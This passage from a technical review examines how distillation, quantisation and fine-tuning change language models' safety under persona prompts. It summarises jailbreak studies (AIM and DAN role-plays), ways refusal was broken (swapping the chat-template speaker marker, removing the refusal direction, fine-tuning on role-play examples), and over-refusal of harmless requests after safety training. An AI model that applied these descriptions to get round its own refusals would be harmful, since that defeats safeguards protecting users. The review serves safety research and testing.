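The 70B Llama student shows the opposite pattern. With attack text in the request, its unsafe rate on AdvBench was 58.6%, compared with 7.9% for the original chat model. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, which counts a response as unsafe if either the reasoning trace or the final answer is unsafe, since only the student writes a trace. In four other models, counting the trace raised the average unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench from 10.8% to 16.3%. An increase of that size would explain only a small part of the 51-point gap. But the two Llama figures alone can't show whether the student had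 become more sensitive to the attack or was already much less safe without it.

The researchers also compared 56 jailbreak techniques and found role-play among the most effective. One role-play prompt, known as AIM, succeeded every time against four models, including Gemma 3 27B. None of the four was distilled from R1, and the researchers don't compare distilled models with their originals when they discuss role-play. Users write these role-play prompts, usually with the explicit aim of making the model drop its rules, whereas a company's persona prompt may only ask for a cheerful tone. A distilled model could therefore resist one kind of prompt but not the other.

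### The persona or any long prompt?

A persona prompt might change a distilled model's behaviour because the model adopts the character, or because any long system prompt disturbs it. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* argues for the second explanation, based on tests of two models distilled from R1, one built on Llama 8B and one on Qwen 7B. The researchers gave each model 12 personas. Eight were experts in subjects such as mathematics or writing, and four were defined by a general manner, such as that of a critic or a safety monitor.

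The main test was MT-Bench, in which a judge model scores open-ended answers from 1 to 10. If the students were using the expertise in the prompt, a mathematics expert should have helped most with mathematics. But the matched expert was no better than the average of all 12 personas:

| R1 student | Default prompt | Average of all personas | Matched expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 6.51 | 6.75 | 6.73 |
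| Qwen 7B | 6.78 | 6.73 | 6.73 |

Averaged over the two students distilled from R1, every persona improved the answers in reasoning, coding and science, which the researchers believe dominate R1's distillation data. They attribute most of the improvement to the length of the prompt, because they think any long, structured prompt triggers the reasoning that the students learned from R1.

The results fit this explanation, but the main experiment doesn't include a long prompt without a persona. It shows only that the expert's subject made little difference. A prompt of the same length about the history of lighthouses, for example, would test whether the student needs a persona at all. The improvements are also uncertain. The Qwen student's coding score rose from 5.10 to 6.33 with an average persona, but that rise is about the size of the first score's margin of 1.2. Its overall score fell slightly,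 so the general benefit of a longer prompt appears in only one of the two students.

Prompt length can't explain how the 32B student responded to harmful requests. The careless profile and the conscientious, agreeable one are similar in length, but the careless one produced more than three times as many unsafe replies. With 160 requests for each profile, a 15-point difference is about four times its standard error. At least one distilled model therefore responds to what a persona prompt describes. The smaller students might too, since a persona's subject could affect whether a model helps with fraud even if it doesn't affect how well the model answers physics questions.

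### Does any of these studies measure an interaction?

None of the studies reports an interaction between distillation and personas. Li and colleagues tested a distilled model but not its original, and the study of 32 models doesn't pair distilled models with their originals when it discusses role-play. The expert-persona study comes closest, because it has results with and without a persona for both chat models and models distilled from R1. The table below shows refusal rates, averaged over three sets of harmful requests, and scores on the knowledge test MMLU.

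| Model | Refusal, default prompt | Refusal, matched persona | MMLU, default prompt | MMLU, matched persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.9% | 62.0% | 68.4% | 46.3% |
| R1 student, Llama 8B | 0.0% | 0.1% | 53.1% | 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.3% | 67.3% | 71.7% | 69.0% |
| R1 student, Qwen 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 52.6% | 34.4% |

For harmful requests, the matched persona is presumably the safety monitor. It raised refusal by 9.1 points in Llama and by 0.1 points in the student, so the interaction, which is the student's change minus the original model's, is -9.0 points. For the Qwen pair it is -7.0 points. On these figures, distillation made the models less responsive to a protective persona. A developer who used such a persona to make an R1 student refuse harmful requests would see almost no increase in refusals.

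The matched persona lowered the distilled student's knowledge score much less than the chat model's in the Llama pair, but much more in the Qwen pair. It cut Llama's MMLU score by 22.1 points and its student's by only 2.6. In the Qwen pair, it cut the chat model's score by 2.7 points and the student's by 18.2. Some of these losses may come from answers in the wrong format, since Llama with a persona scored 21.8% on social science, below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

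The Qwen models are also a poor match. The study of 32 models lists that R1 student's starting point as Qwen2.5-Math 7B, a mathematics model, not the chat model in the table. The expert-persona researchers say that R1's training data contained no safety examples and that distillation destroyed the students' earlier safety training, but this student may have had little to begin with.

The refusal rates of zero are suspicious as well. Deniz and colleagues gave the R1 student of Llama 3.1 8B a safety alignment score of 73.4 out of 100, which would be surprising if it never refused. If the scoring checked for refusals only at the start of each reply, it could have missed those that came after a long reasoning trace. A reply can also be harmless without containing a refusal, so a refusal rate of zero doesn't mean every reply was unsafe.

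Even if the refusal rates of zero are correct, they can't test the claim about personas making distilled models less safe, because these students had no refusals left to remove. They only allow a test of personas that make the models safer.

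## Are lightly aligned models easier to move with a persona?

Safety training makes a model harder to attack, and the attacks tested include role-play. It isn't known whether ordinary personas, such as a cheerful assistant, change lightly aligned models more than well-aligned ones. Two experiments from 2026 come closest to a fair test because they compare copies of the same model trained in different ways, but their main results don't separate the effect of role-play from the model's general willingness to answer harmful requests.

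Light alignment could make a model either easier or harder to move with a persona. Post-training gives a model a default character that refuses harmful requests, and with less post-training that character could be easier to replace. But post-training also teaches a model to follow instructions, including persona prompts, so a lightly aligned model could be worse at adopting a persona.

### The Assistant as one character among many

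*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, because predicting text means predicting what different people would write. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose replies the user reads. On this account, the Assistant's traits largely explain how a chat model behaves.

The persona selection model can explain some odd results from training. For example, models trained to write insecure code have later produced statements about wanting to harm people, which has no obvious connection with code. Marks and colleagues reason that a person who slips security holes into code is more likely to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious character more probable. If the training prompts openly ask for insecure code, writing it is no longer a sign of malice, and the wider bad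 behaviour doesn't appear.

Marks and colleagues also cite features inside models that respond to sycophancy or secrecy in ordinary text. When researchers strengthen these features, the Assistant becomes sycophantic or secretive, so it seems to share features with the other characters. They are unsure how complete their account is.

They don't put numbers on it, but Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, shows why light training might matter:

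odds of another character after the prompt = odds before the prompt × how much better the prompt fits that character than the Assistant

Suppose the odds of a reckless character over the Assistant are 1 to 1,000 in a heavily trained model and 1 to 20 in a lightly trained one. A persona prompt that fits the reckless character 50 times better than it fits the Assistant multiplies those odds by 50. The character's odds become 1 to 20 in the heavily trained model, so its probability rises from 0.1% to about 5%, and 2.5 to 1 in the lightly trained model, where its probability rises from about 5% to 71%.

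In this invented example, the prompt multiplies the odds by 50 in both models, so they are equally sensitive by that measure. The lightly trained model just starts closer to the point where its behaviour changes.

The calculation assumes that a persona prompt replaces the Assistant with someone else. A model could instead remain the Assistant and play the character as an actor would, keeping the Assistant's limits. A cheerful gardener persona might then change the tone of a reply without making a harmful answer more likely, even in a lightly aligned model.

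### The assistant axis

Lu and colleagues (2026) found a direction in models' activations that affects how readily they take on a character. Anthropic, which supported the research, describes how they found it in three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They prompted each model to play 275 characters, from editor to ghost, and recorded its activations over many replies. The assistant axis is a difference between averages:

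assistant axis = average activation as the Assistant - average activation as other characters

Arditi and colleagues used the same kind of calculation for the refusal direction, but they compared harmful and harmless requests instead of characters.

The researchers also identified the direction along which the characters differed most. In all three models, it closely matched the assistant axis. Roles such as consultant and analyst lay near the Assistant's end, and ghosts, hermits and leviathans lay near the other.

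The axis doesn't seem to come from post-training. Repeating the analysis on base versions of some of the models gave a very similar axis, with therapists, consultants and coaches at the Assistant's end. This fits the idea that post-training builds on characters the model learned in pre-training.

To test whether the axis affects behaviour, the researchers pushed the models' activations along it. Pushing towards the Assistant made the models more resistant to role-play prompts, and pushing away made them more willing to adopt another identity. Some then invented human backstories, names and years of work experience. When pushed hard enough, models sometimes wrote in a mystical, theatrical style whatever the prompt.

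Moving along the axis also changed safety behaviour. The researchers used 1,100 jailbreak attempts that assigned the model a character likely to help with harm, such as an extremist or a criminal hacker. Pushing the model towards the Assistant significantly reduced harmful replies. Instead, it either refused or discussed the subject safely.

A constant push could reduce a model's abilities, so they also tried a lighter method called activation capping. They measured the normal range of positions along the axis when the model behaves as the Assistant, and changed an activation only if it fell outside that range. If the normal range were 20 to 40, capping would move an activation at 12 up to 20 and leave one at 30 alone. Capping cut harmful replies by about half without lowering scores on ability tests. The harmful replies that remained suggest that these jailbreaks can also work without moving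 the model out of the Assistant's range.

In another test, the first message gave the model a character and later messages contained harmful requests. Models that stayed near the Assistant's end rarely complied. Models far from it sometimes complied, though some characters at that distance still refused.

These experiments change a model's activations but not its weights, so they are good evidence that a model's position on the axis affects its response to personas. They don't show that light training leaves a model in a worse position. The base and chat versions had similar axes, but that doesn't show how far a persona prompt would move each one. Testing the claim about light alignment would still require measuring how far the same persona moves two versions of a model with different amounts of safety training.

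### Why less training might make a persona weaker

Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) reported in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* that models trained with human feedback were easier to steer with personas. Given a description of a person, these models were better at producing views that person might hold, especially views associated with political liberals and women. If more post-training makes models better at following personas, a lightly post-trained model might respond less to them.

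The study measured opinions, not refusal or sycophancy, so it tests whether models follow a persona rather than whether they lose safe behaviour under one. But a model that can't play an unrestricted character convincingly may also be harder to misuse with such a persona, and may respond little to one meant to improve safety. In the expert-persona study, for example, a protective persona raised refusal in chat models but hardly at all in students distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

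The arguments for and against depend on different parts of post-training. If a developer trained a model thoroughly to follow instructions but gave it few examples of refusal, the model would play a character well and have little to stop the character from doing harm, so by both arguments it would be easy to misuse. A model with little post-training of any kind might refuse less often but also ignore much of the persona prompt. "Lightly aligned" could describe either model, and comparing Claude with Nova Lite can't separate the effects of instruction training and refusal training, because the two models may differ in both.

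### Changing the amount of safety training

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) ran a nearly ideal test of light alignment in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They post-trained the same base models several times, changing only the mix of training examples. Each mix had 300,000 single-turn conversations. Safety prompts made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 30% or 60% of them, and general requests made up the rest.

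They then tested the models on eight sets of attacks. One set, called DAN ("do anything now"), puts harmful requests inside role-plays. The others include plain harmful requests, persuasively reworded ones, and text that a program optimises to get past refusals. For most sets, an attack counted as successful if any of five replies was harmful.

The average attack success rate fell sharply when the training included some safety examples, but raising their share above 5% (15,000 examples) helped only slightly. This would make sense if post-training mainly selects a character that already exists, although a model could also learn a simple habit of refusing from 15,000 examples.

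The result supports the claim that very light alignment makes models less safe under attack. It can't show whether light alignment changes the effect of role-play, because the average combines DAN with seven other sets of attacks.

The experiment also doesn't include the kind of persona a company might use. Minder and colleagues trained the models without a system prompt, so the models weren't trained to follow one. The model with no safety prompts was still partly aligned, because a larger model wrote all the example replies, including those to ordinary requests, with a list of principles in its context. A developer who used replies from an unfiltered source might get a less safe model.

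### Values added during pretraining

The same study was mainly a test of whether safety training works better when it starts earlier. Minder and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. A classifier scored the training documents for harmful content. For about 10% of the documents, half of them harmful and half harmless, another language model wrote a short first-person comment judging the document against a written constitution of 35 principles on subjects such as honesty and autonomy.

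A special marker came before each comment and, in post-training, before the Assistant's replies. The aim was to create a character with the right values during pretraining and then connect the Assistant to it. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training text.

The researchers compared five versions of each model. One was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, one only in a final stage, and one at both times. The other two were trained without the comments, and one of these also did not learn from the harmful documents. All five then had the same post-training.

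In early results from the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the version with comments throughout pretraining had a mean attack success rate of 1.7%, which the team reported as 63% lower than the baseline. This implies a baseline of about 4.6% and an absolute difference of about 3 points. The test used five sets of attacks, including DAN role-plays. The version with comments only in the final stage did worse, although some of the confidence intervals overlapped.

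In the full study, however, comments in the final stage alone worked as well as comments throughout pretraining, or slightly better, at both model sizes. Starting early therefore doesn't seem to be necessary for resisting jailbreaks. All versions with comments still resisted attacks better than those without.

Starting early had a clearer effect on moral choices. The researchers gave the models dilemmas in which one option was risky, such as hiding fabricated results from a drug trial. Among the 3-billion-parameter models, the one that saw comments throughout chose the risky option 19 points less often than the one that saw them only at the end. At the smaller size, the difference was about 4 points. The tests compared the probabilities the models gave to each answer, because models this small often hedge or refuse when they write freely.

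The five versions behaved differently after identical post-training, so models with the same amount of post-training can differ in how well they resist attacks. A developer who judges alignment only by the number of safety examples in post-training would miss this difference.

The resistance to attacks was also easy to remove. Replacing the special marker that labels the speaker in the chat template with the ordinary word "assistant" broke refusal in every version. Refusal fell most in the versions with comments, though their values hardly changed. Removing the refusal direction also broke refusal in every version, but the models that had seen comments from the start kept their lead on the moral choices.

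If a model refuses mainly when a particular marker introduces its reply, as the label test may indicate, using a persona to give the speaker a different identity might also weaken refusal. But a persona prompt normally leaves the marker in place, so it might have much less effect. The loss of refusal could also come from an unfamiliar format rather than a change of character, as in the plain-text tests by Budathoki and colleagues.

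Later training can turn a well-aligned model into a lightly aligned one. Minder and colleagues fine-tuned the post-trained models on 60,000 examples from a chemistry education dataset. The success rate of direct harmful requests from JailbreakBench, none of which used a persona, rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Adding 3,000 of the earlier safety examples to the chemistry data kept the rate near 2%.

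### Six ways to fine-tune the same model

Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, studied this kind of loss in more detail. They started with five finished chat models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and fine-tuned copies of each on mathematics, engineering, law or cybersecurity. All copies used LoRA with the same settings. The difference was the training method:

- Supervised fine-tuning imitates the reference answers.
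- DPO makes a preferred reply more probable relative to a rejected one.
- ORPO does both.
- KL-regularised fine-tuning adds a penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities.
- Conditional fine-tuning adds a label such as "safe" to the prompt, in training and in use.
- Inoculation prompting adds instructions to half the training prompts that openly ask for a bad behaviour, such as a logical fallacy. The hope is that the model will link the behaviour to the instruction and not learn it more generally.

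The study writes the ORPO loss as follows:

loss = imitation loss - weight × log σ(log-probability of safe reply - log-probability of unsafe reply)

The function σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The second part of the loss shrinks as the safe reply becomes more probable relative to the unsafe one, so training pushes the model to keep favouring safe replies while it learns mathematics.

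The researchers attacked the models with five kinds of prompt. Two assign a character (DAN and another role-play), one asks the model to begin by saying it is happy to help, one frames the request as a Wikipedia article, and one translates it into Zulu. DAN is the most relevant here because it tells the model to play an AI that ignores the rules. For Llama 3.1 8B trained on school mathematics, DAN's success rate was similar across all six training methods after 25,000 to 50,000 tokens. With more training, DAN succeeded most often against models trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and least often against those trained with ORPO.

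So how a model is fine-tuned can affect its vulnerability to a hostile persona, even when the training data is harmless. But the DAN success rate alone doesn't measure the persona's effect, because the fine-tuned model may also answer harmful requests more often without DAN.

The averages over all five attacks don't fit the study's conclusions very well. These are the attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over all amounts of training:

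| Training method | Mathematics | Engineering | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.5% | 11.9% | 12.3% | 12.4% |
| DPO | 9.1% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 11.6% |
| ORPO | 6.8% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 11.5% |
| KL-regularised | 11.5% | 11.0% | 12.0% | 11.7% |
| Conditional | 9.5% | 10.8% | 12.3% | 11.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1% | 12.4% | 11.8% | 11.2% |

Outside mathematics, the methods differ by at most 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error. In mathematics, ORPO has the lowest rate, as Vennemeyer and colleagues say. They also say that supervised fine-tuning made models the most vulnerable and that the KL penalty limited the damage, but the table ranks supervised fine-tuning second safest and the KL method least safe. Averaging over short and long training would partly hide a difference that appeared late in training, but it shouldn't reverse the order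 if the methods started out equal.

ORPO's advantage may also come from its data. ORPO used pairs of safe and unsafe replies and supervised fine-tuning did not, so the two differed in safety content as well as training method. However, DPO also used unsafe replies, and the model trained with it still became vulnerable to DAN, so the pairs alone can't explain the result.

In some cases, the safer method left the model less accurate. After 800,000 tokens of mathematics training, attacks succeeded 8.7% of the time with ORPO, and the model answered 60.0% of the problems correctly. With inoculation prompting, the figures were 9.3% and 73.5%. A developer might reasonably accept a 0.6-point higher attack success rate for a 13.5-point gain in accuracy.

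### Does fine-tuning change the default character?

The same study measured "persona drift", its term for a change in the model's default character after training, not for the model's response to a persona prompt. The researchers asked the models about statements that a Machiavellian, narcissistic or psychopathic person would agree with, and measured the probability of an answer that matched the trait.

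Training on mathematics made such answers more likely, but mainly after at least 400,000 tokens. The increase was clear with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and inoculation prompting. With ORPO and the KL penalty, the models remained statistically indistinguishable from the original. Inoculation prompting therefore seemed to protect refusal but not the default character, so refusal and character may be partly separate.

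If fine-tuning makes a model's default character less like the Assistant, a persona prompt might replace that character more easily. But a model can agree with more unpleasant statements on a questionnaire without being easier to change with a prompt. The researchers also tested truthfulness and sycophancy with TruthfulQA, and scores stayed fairly stable with most methods. These scores give no sign that the drift made the models more sycophantic, although the test didn't include personas.

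### What happens in long conversations?

If post-training creates a strong default character, a model given a persona might return to that default as a conversation goes on. *Persistent Personas?* tested this with seven chat models and eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. Some conversations were interviews that invited the model to play its role, and others were made up of ordinary requests, such as for recipes and travel plans.

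The researchers cut each long conversation at ten points, from start to end, and added the test questions at each point, because generating a new conversation for every question would have taken too much compute. To test safety, they used XSTest, which pairs harmful questions with harmless ones that sound similar, such as how to "kill" a computer program.

The models' extra compliance with harmful questions at the start faded as the conversations went on. In the interviews, though, they refused more and more of the harmless questions. For example, Gemma 3 27B, playing a character called Mary Sibley, at first answered a question about staging a massacre for a television programme but refused it after 102 rounds.

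The models also lost their personas over time. By the end, the number of word patterns that distinguished the persona's replies from ordinary ones had fallen by 41%. They lost their personas faster in the task conversations, which fits the results on the assistant axis. In simulated conversations without an assigned persona, coding kept models close to the Assistant, while emotional conversations and discussions of the model's own nature moved them away. Ordinary work seems to move models towards the Assistant, whether or not they start with another persona.

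The initial loss of safety may be smaller than it looks. The scoring treated any reply that wasn't an explicit refusal as an answer, even a joke. In one published example, a model playing the office manager Michael Scott is asked how to shoot a politician and talks about exposing the politician's failings instead. That reply isn't an explicit refusal, but it doesn't help anyone commit violence. In other examples, the character begins to give harmful advice, so some of the effect is probably real.

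Replies with and without a persona differed less in larger models, on both safety and other tasks. This pattern held in a statistical model that allowed for differences between model families and characters. Some difference remained even in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues similarly found that personas affect refusal less in more capable models.

Size alone may not be the cause, because developers can train the large and small models in a family differently. A small model might respond more to a persona because it is less capable or because it had less effective safety training. The study has only three pairs of models from the same family and never varies training while keeping size fixed, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

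## How can compressed models be tested under personas and kept safe?

A direct test is to give the original model and its compressed copy the same prompts, with and without each persona, and compare how the persona changes each model's responses. Anyone who can run both models can do this, but it takes many more prompts than most persona studies have used. Several methods can make compressed models safer, but their published tests mostly use harmful requests and jailbreaks, so it's unclear how well they work under ordinary personas.

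### How to run the test

Suppose a garden centre wants to put a cheerful assistant on a 4-bit build. A developer could test it like this:

1. Load the 16-bit original, the 4-bit build and an 8-bit build in the same program, with the same chat template and settings. (For a distilled student, the best comparison is the same model before distillation.)
2. Write the system prompts. These should include the product's own persona, a few riskier ones, a protective one such as Skeptic, and a neutral prompt of similar length. Some runs should have no system prompt at all.
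3. Collect three sets of user messages: harmful requests, false claims that the user confidently believes, and harmless requests that sound harmful. Add some true claims to the second set, to catch a model that disputes everything.
4. Give every message to every model under every system prompt, and label the replies.
5. Calculate the interaction for each persona.

The developer should score refusal of harmful requests, refusal of harmless requests and sycophancy separately. If a persona raises a build's refusal rate by 10 percentage points for both harmful and harmless requests, a single safety score could hide that the build has become more cautious but no better at recognising harm.

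The 8-bit build is a near-lossless baseline, as it was for Kaya. If it shows as large an interaction as the 4-bit build, coarse rounding probably isn't the cause.

Personas make automatic labelling harder because a model may refuse in character. A model playing a pirate might reply, "That treasure stays buried, matey." One of the measures in *SafeSteer* counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I cannot" or "illegal". A phrase list like this would miss the pirate's refusal and would wrongly count a helpful reply that mentions something illegal. If such errors are more common with the persona, they will look like a persona effect, and if the persona increases them more in the compressed model than in the original, they will look like an interaction between persona and compression.

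People should therefore label a random sample of replies from every combination of model and system prompt, without knowing which model wrote them. With 100 replies per combination, an error rate of 10% has a standard error of 3 points, so a large difference between combinations would be visible. The labels need a separate category for incoherent text.

Testing many personas also produces false alarms. If there are no real interactions, six independent tests at the 5% level have a 26% chance of producing at least one significant result. With six personas and three behaviours, there are 18 tests and the chance rises to 60%. Holm's method corrects for this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/18, the next with 0.05/17, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. A developer can make the correction less severe by choosing in advance the few comparisons that matter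 most.

A developer with dozens of builds could decide which to test first using a check that takes less work, such as Kadadekar's index of refusal wording, although personas also change that wording.

### How many prompts does the test need?

The sample sizes here are original calculations from standard formulas, not published results. Call each combination of model and system prompt a cell. If every cell has a true rate of p and its own independent sample of n prompts, then:

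standard error of the interaction = √(4 × p × (1 - p) / n)

The formula includes a 4 because the interaction combines four measured rates. With a rate of 30% and 20 prompts per cell, as in the alignment floor study, the standard error is √(4 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 20) = 0.205, or about 20 points. An interaction would have to be about 40 points to be significant.

The number of prompts needed to detect a given interaction is:

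n = 4 × p × (1 - p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / interaction²

Here 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the interaction if it is real. For an interaction of 10 points, n is about 660. The last column of the table uses the simplest correction for testing six personas, dividing 0.05 by six.

| Interaction to detect | Prompts per cell, one persona | Prompts per cell, six personas |
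|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 165 | 255 |
| 10 points | 660 | 1,020 |
| 5 points | 2,640 | 4,070 |

Using the same prompts in every cell usually reduces these numbers. Almost any version of a model will refuse some harmful requests and answer others. With separate samples, one cell may get more of the easy requests by chance, which will look like an effect. Using the same prompts compares each request with itself, so its difficulty largely cancels out.

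To analyse paired data, the developer scores each unsafe reply as 1 and each safe reply as 0, calculates the interaction for each prompt, and averages the results. If every pair of the four replies to a prompt has a correlation of r, the required number of prompts is multiplied by 1 - r. Kaya's counts for Qwen2.5 3B in the forced start imply a correlation of about 0.47 between replies from the original and the 4-bit build. If replies with and without a persona were correlated just as strongly, about 350 prompts would be enough to detect a 10-point interaction.

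The saving isn't guaranteed, because a persona can change which requests a model refuses and so weaken the correlation. A pilot run with 100 prompts would give a rough estimate.

Even a large test can't prove there is no interaction. With 660 independent prompts per cell, the 95% confidence interval extends about 7 points either side of the estimate. A developer who measures an interaction of zero can therefore rule out a true interaction of 10 points, but not one of 5.

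### Percentage points or odds?

An interaction in percentage points can disappear or change sign when we measure it in odds. These examples are invented:

| | Original | Compressed copy | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First persona | 10% to 20% | 30% to 49% | +9 points |
| Change in odds | × 2.25 | × 2.25 | none |
| Second persona | 5% to 10% | 30% to 40% | +5 points |
| Change in odds | × 2.1 | × 1.6 | copy less sensitive |

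The two scales give different results because the same proportional change in odds moves a rate near 50% by more points than a rate near zero. A copy that is less safe than its original will often start closer to 50%. A persona can then add more points to the copy's rate than to the original's, even if it multiplies the odds by the same factor in both models.

Percentage points are better for estimating how many more unsafe replies users will see, while odds are often better for judging whether compression has made the model more sensitive. The developer should choose the main scale before looking at the results and report both. The claim that a compressed copy is easier to change is most convincing when both scales support it.

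### Preserving alignment during quantisation

Some protections are meant to make a compressed model behave like the original. If they worked perfectly, personas would affect both models equally (zero interaction), so any persona effect in the original would remain. Others train a model to refuse more often, which may lower the overall rate of unsafe replies but still leave personas with a large effect.

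Ordinary quantisation methods try to keep a model's outputs close to the original's. In their paper on post-training quantisation (PTQ), *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue that this isn't enough, because it doesn't prioritise the behaviour that safety training added. Their method changes the objective that the program optimises before rounding the weights.

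It builds on a trick in which the program multiplies a layer's weights by a matrix and its inputs by the inverse of that matrix:

output = weights × inputs = (weights × T) × (inverse of T × inputs)

Before rounding, the two matrices cancel and the output is unchanged. After rounding, the error depends on T, so the program can look for a T that does less damage. Wee and colleagues choose it by minimising this loss:

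loss = distance from the chat model - 0.75 × distance from the base model

The method pulls the build towards the chat model and pushes it away from the base model, which has had no safety training. It measures the distance to the chat model over the 500 tokens to which the chat model gives the highest probabilities. It measures the distance to the base model over the 500 tokens whose probabilities differ most between the chat and base models. If the chat model begins its reply to a harmful request with "Sorry" 90% of the time and the base model does so 2% of the time, "Sorry" will be in the second set.

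Wee and colleagues stored both the weights and the activations at 4 bits, which is harsher than storing only the weights. These are scores on SafetyBench, the multiple-choice test of safety knowledge:

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 16-bit | 50.3 | 42.7 | 61.9 |
| Chat model, 16-bit | 62.6 | 50.0 | 69.4 |
| Best earlier 4-bit method | 57.5 | 48.9 | 66.5 |
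| Contrastive loss, 4-bit | 60.1 | 49.7 | 66.8 |

The gain is clearest for Llama 3.1 and very small for Qwen2. The researchers tuned the settings on Llama 3.1 with the same benchmark, so its 2.6-point gain may be slightly overstated.

Kharinaev and colleagues found that SafetyBench can't detect a loss of refusal. A chart of attack success on AdvBench requests for Qwen2 7B is better evidence, and it shows the contrastive method doing better than the other 4-bit methods. It is also unclear how much the contrastive loss captures about refusal, because the method optimised it on 128 samples of Wikipedia text, which contain no harmful requests.

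Optimising Llama 2 7B with this method took about 26 minutes on one GPU, compared with 22 for the earlier method it extends, and the finished build runs no slower. Compared with the earlier method, average accuracy on 11 general tasks was 0.2 points higher for Llama 3.1 and 1.1 points lower for Llama 2. The developer needs both the base and chat versions of the model. Wee and colleagues did not test persona prompts or refusal of harmless requests, and they leave weight-only builds, the usual kind for home use, to future work.

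Developers can also make a model more robust before anyone quantises it. After ordinary safety training, Liu and colleagues nudge the weights in a random direction and then the opposite one, measuring the safety loss each time. They use the difference to update the weights, concentrating on the layers where noise and rounding harm safety most. They report that a few such steps make alignment more robust. This should help most if safety is fragile to small weight changes in general. It may help less with shifts like those Kaya measured, because these seemed to depend partly on the direction of the rounding error, and random nudges rarely point that way.

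### Repairing a quantised model

*Q-resafe* repairs the safety of existing compressed models. It uses the original model to guide the creation of a safety dataset, then trains the compressed model on that dataset with DPO. It changes only the weights that matter most for safety, to keep the model as useful as before.

The case for the repair rests on an audit of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. Some quantisation methods also train the model on example conversations to recover lost quality. The researchers tried this with ten harmless examples, ten harmful ones, and ten that contained no harmful instructions but taught the model to comply, often through role-play. These are attack success rates for the 4-bit builds of Llama, whose original had a rate of 0.3%:

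| Method | Harmless examples | Role-play examples | Harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 18.5% | 75.5% | 77.4% |
| LLM-QAT | 16.9% | 82.9% | 71.2% |
| QLoRA | 42.3% | 83.4% | 85.3% |

Training on ten examples was enough to break Llama's refusals. Role-play examples did about as much damage as openly harmful ones in Llama, and more in Gemma. Personas in training data can therefore weaken a model's refusals, even if no persona appears in the prompt later.

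However, most of this damage probably comes from the extra training, not from rounding. In the same audit, Llama's 8-bit builds were almost as unsafe as its 4-bit builds, with every figure within 7 points, and 8-bit rounding alone does very little in other audits. AWQ, which involves no such training, raised Llama's attack success rate at 4 bits by about 13 points, from 29.8% to 42.4%, in a test with more random sampling.

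*Q-resafe* reports that the repair restores a quantised model's safety to the original model's level with little loss of usefulness. The audit measures usefulness with MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, which score general answers and don't directly count refusals of harmless requests. Its safety tests use harmful requests from AdvBench, and the personas appear only in the training examples. Wee and colleagues, who propose a rival method, object that the repair needs extra curated data. They also object that it loses some of quantisation's efficiency because it works only on the weights and stores them at mixed precision.

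A developer could adapt this kind of repair to personas by including persona prompts in the safety dataset. The compressed model would then learn to respond as the original does under each persona, which is what a zero interaction requires.

### On-policy distillation for safety

A distilled student may have no safer version to learn from. On-policy self-distillation (OPSA), described in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, avoids this problem by using the student as its own teacher. The student writes the replies, as in other on-policy distillation. The teacher is a frozen copy of the student that is given a safety instruction with each harmful request and an instruction encouraging it to help with each harmless one. The finished model needs neither instruction.

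The safety instruction has to work on the frozen copy, so the researchers generated 30 candidate instructions and measured how often each one turned an unsafe reply into a safe one. Instructions that did this more often produced safer student models. A protective persona could probably serve as the instruction, and training would then build its effect into the student's weights.

The researchers tested OPSA on three Qwen3 models and two students distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Each cell shows the results before and after training. The figures for unsafe replies are averages over three sets of harmful requests, and the harmless requests come from the WildJailbreak benchmark.

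| Model | Unsafe replies | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning and coding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 65.9% to 15.4% | 0.2% to 7.6% | 51.7 to 48.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 49.2% to 3.9% | 0.0% to 20.8% | 71.4 to 72.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.3% to 1.9% | 0.5% to 11.3% | 84.0 to 86.6 |
| R1 student, 1.5B | 73.3% to 32.3% | 0.5% to 8.7% | 61.2 to 60.9 |
| R1 student, 8B | 54.8% to 8.8% | 0.5% to 8.1% | 73.0 to 71.8 |

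All five models became much safer and mostly kept their reasoning ability. Models trained with OPSA reportedly refused fewer harmless requests than those trained with ThinkSafe, an earlier method that fine-tunes a model on its own safe answers. But they always refused more of these requests than the untrained models did, and Qwen3 1.7B refused about one in five.

The closest match to a persona in the main tests is a set of human-written jailbreak templates from research on "do anything now" prompts. On the 8B R1 student, OPSA cut their average success rate from 57.0% to 20.9%, though ThinkSafe reduced it further, to 10.8%. After OPSA, at least one template still worked for 98.7% of the harmful behaviours tested, so OPSA offers limited protection against a user who tries many role-plays. These tests don't show how the model behaves under a company's cheerful or outgoing persona.

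*SafeSteer* instead creates its teacher by adding the refusal direction to a model's activations. This teacher refuses nearly everything, including a request for advice on cleaning a showerhead. To avoid passing on this over-refusal, the method trains the student only on the probabilities of 50 tokens that the teacher uses much more than the original model does, such as "Sorry" and "illegal". Training requires only 100 harmful requests.

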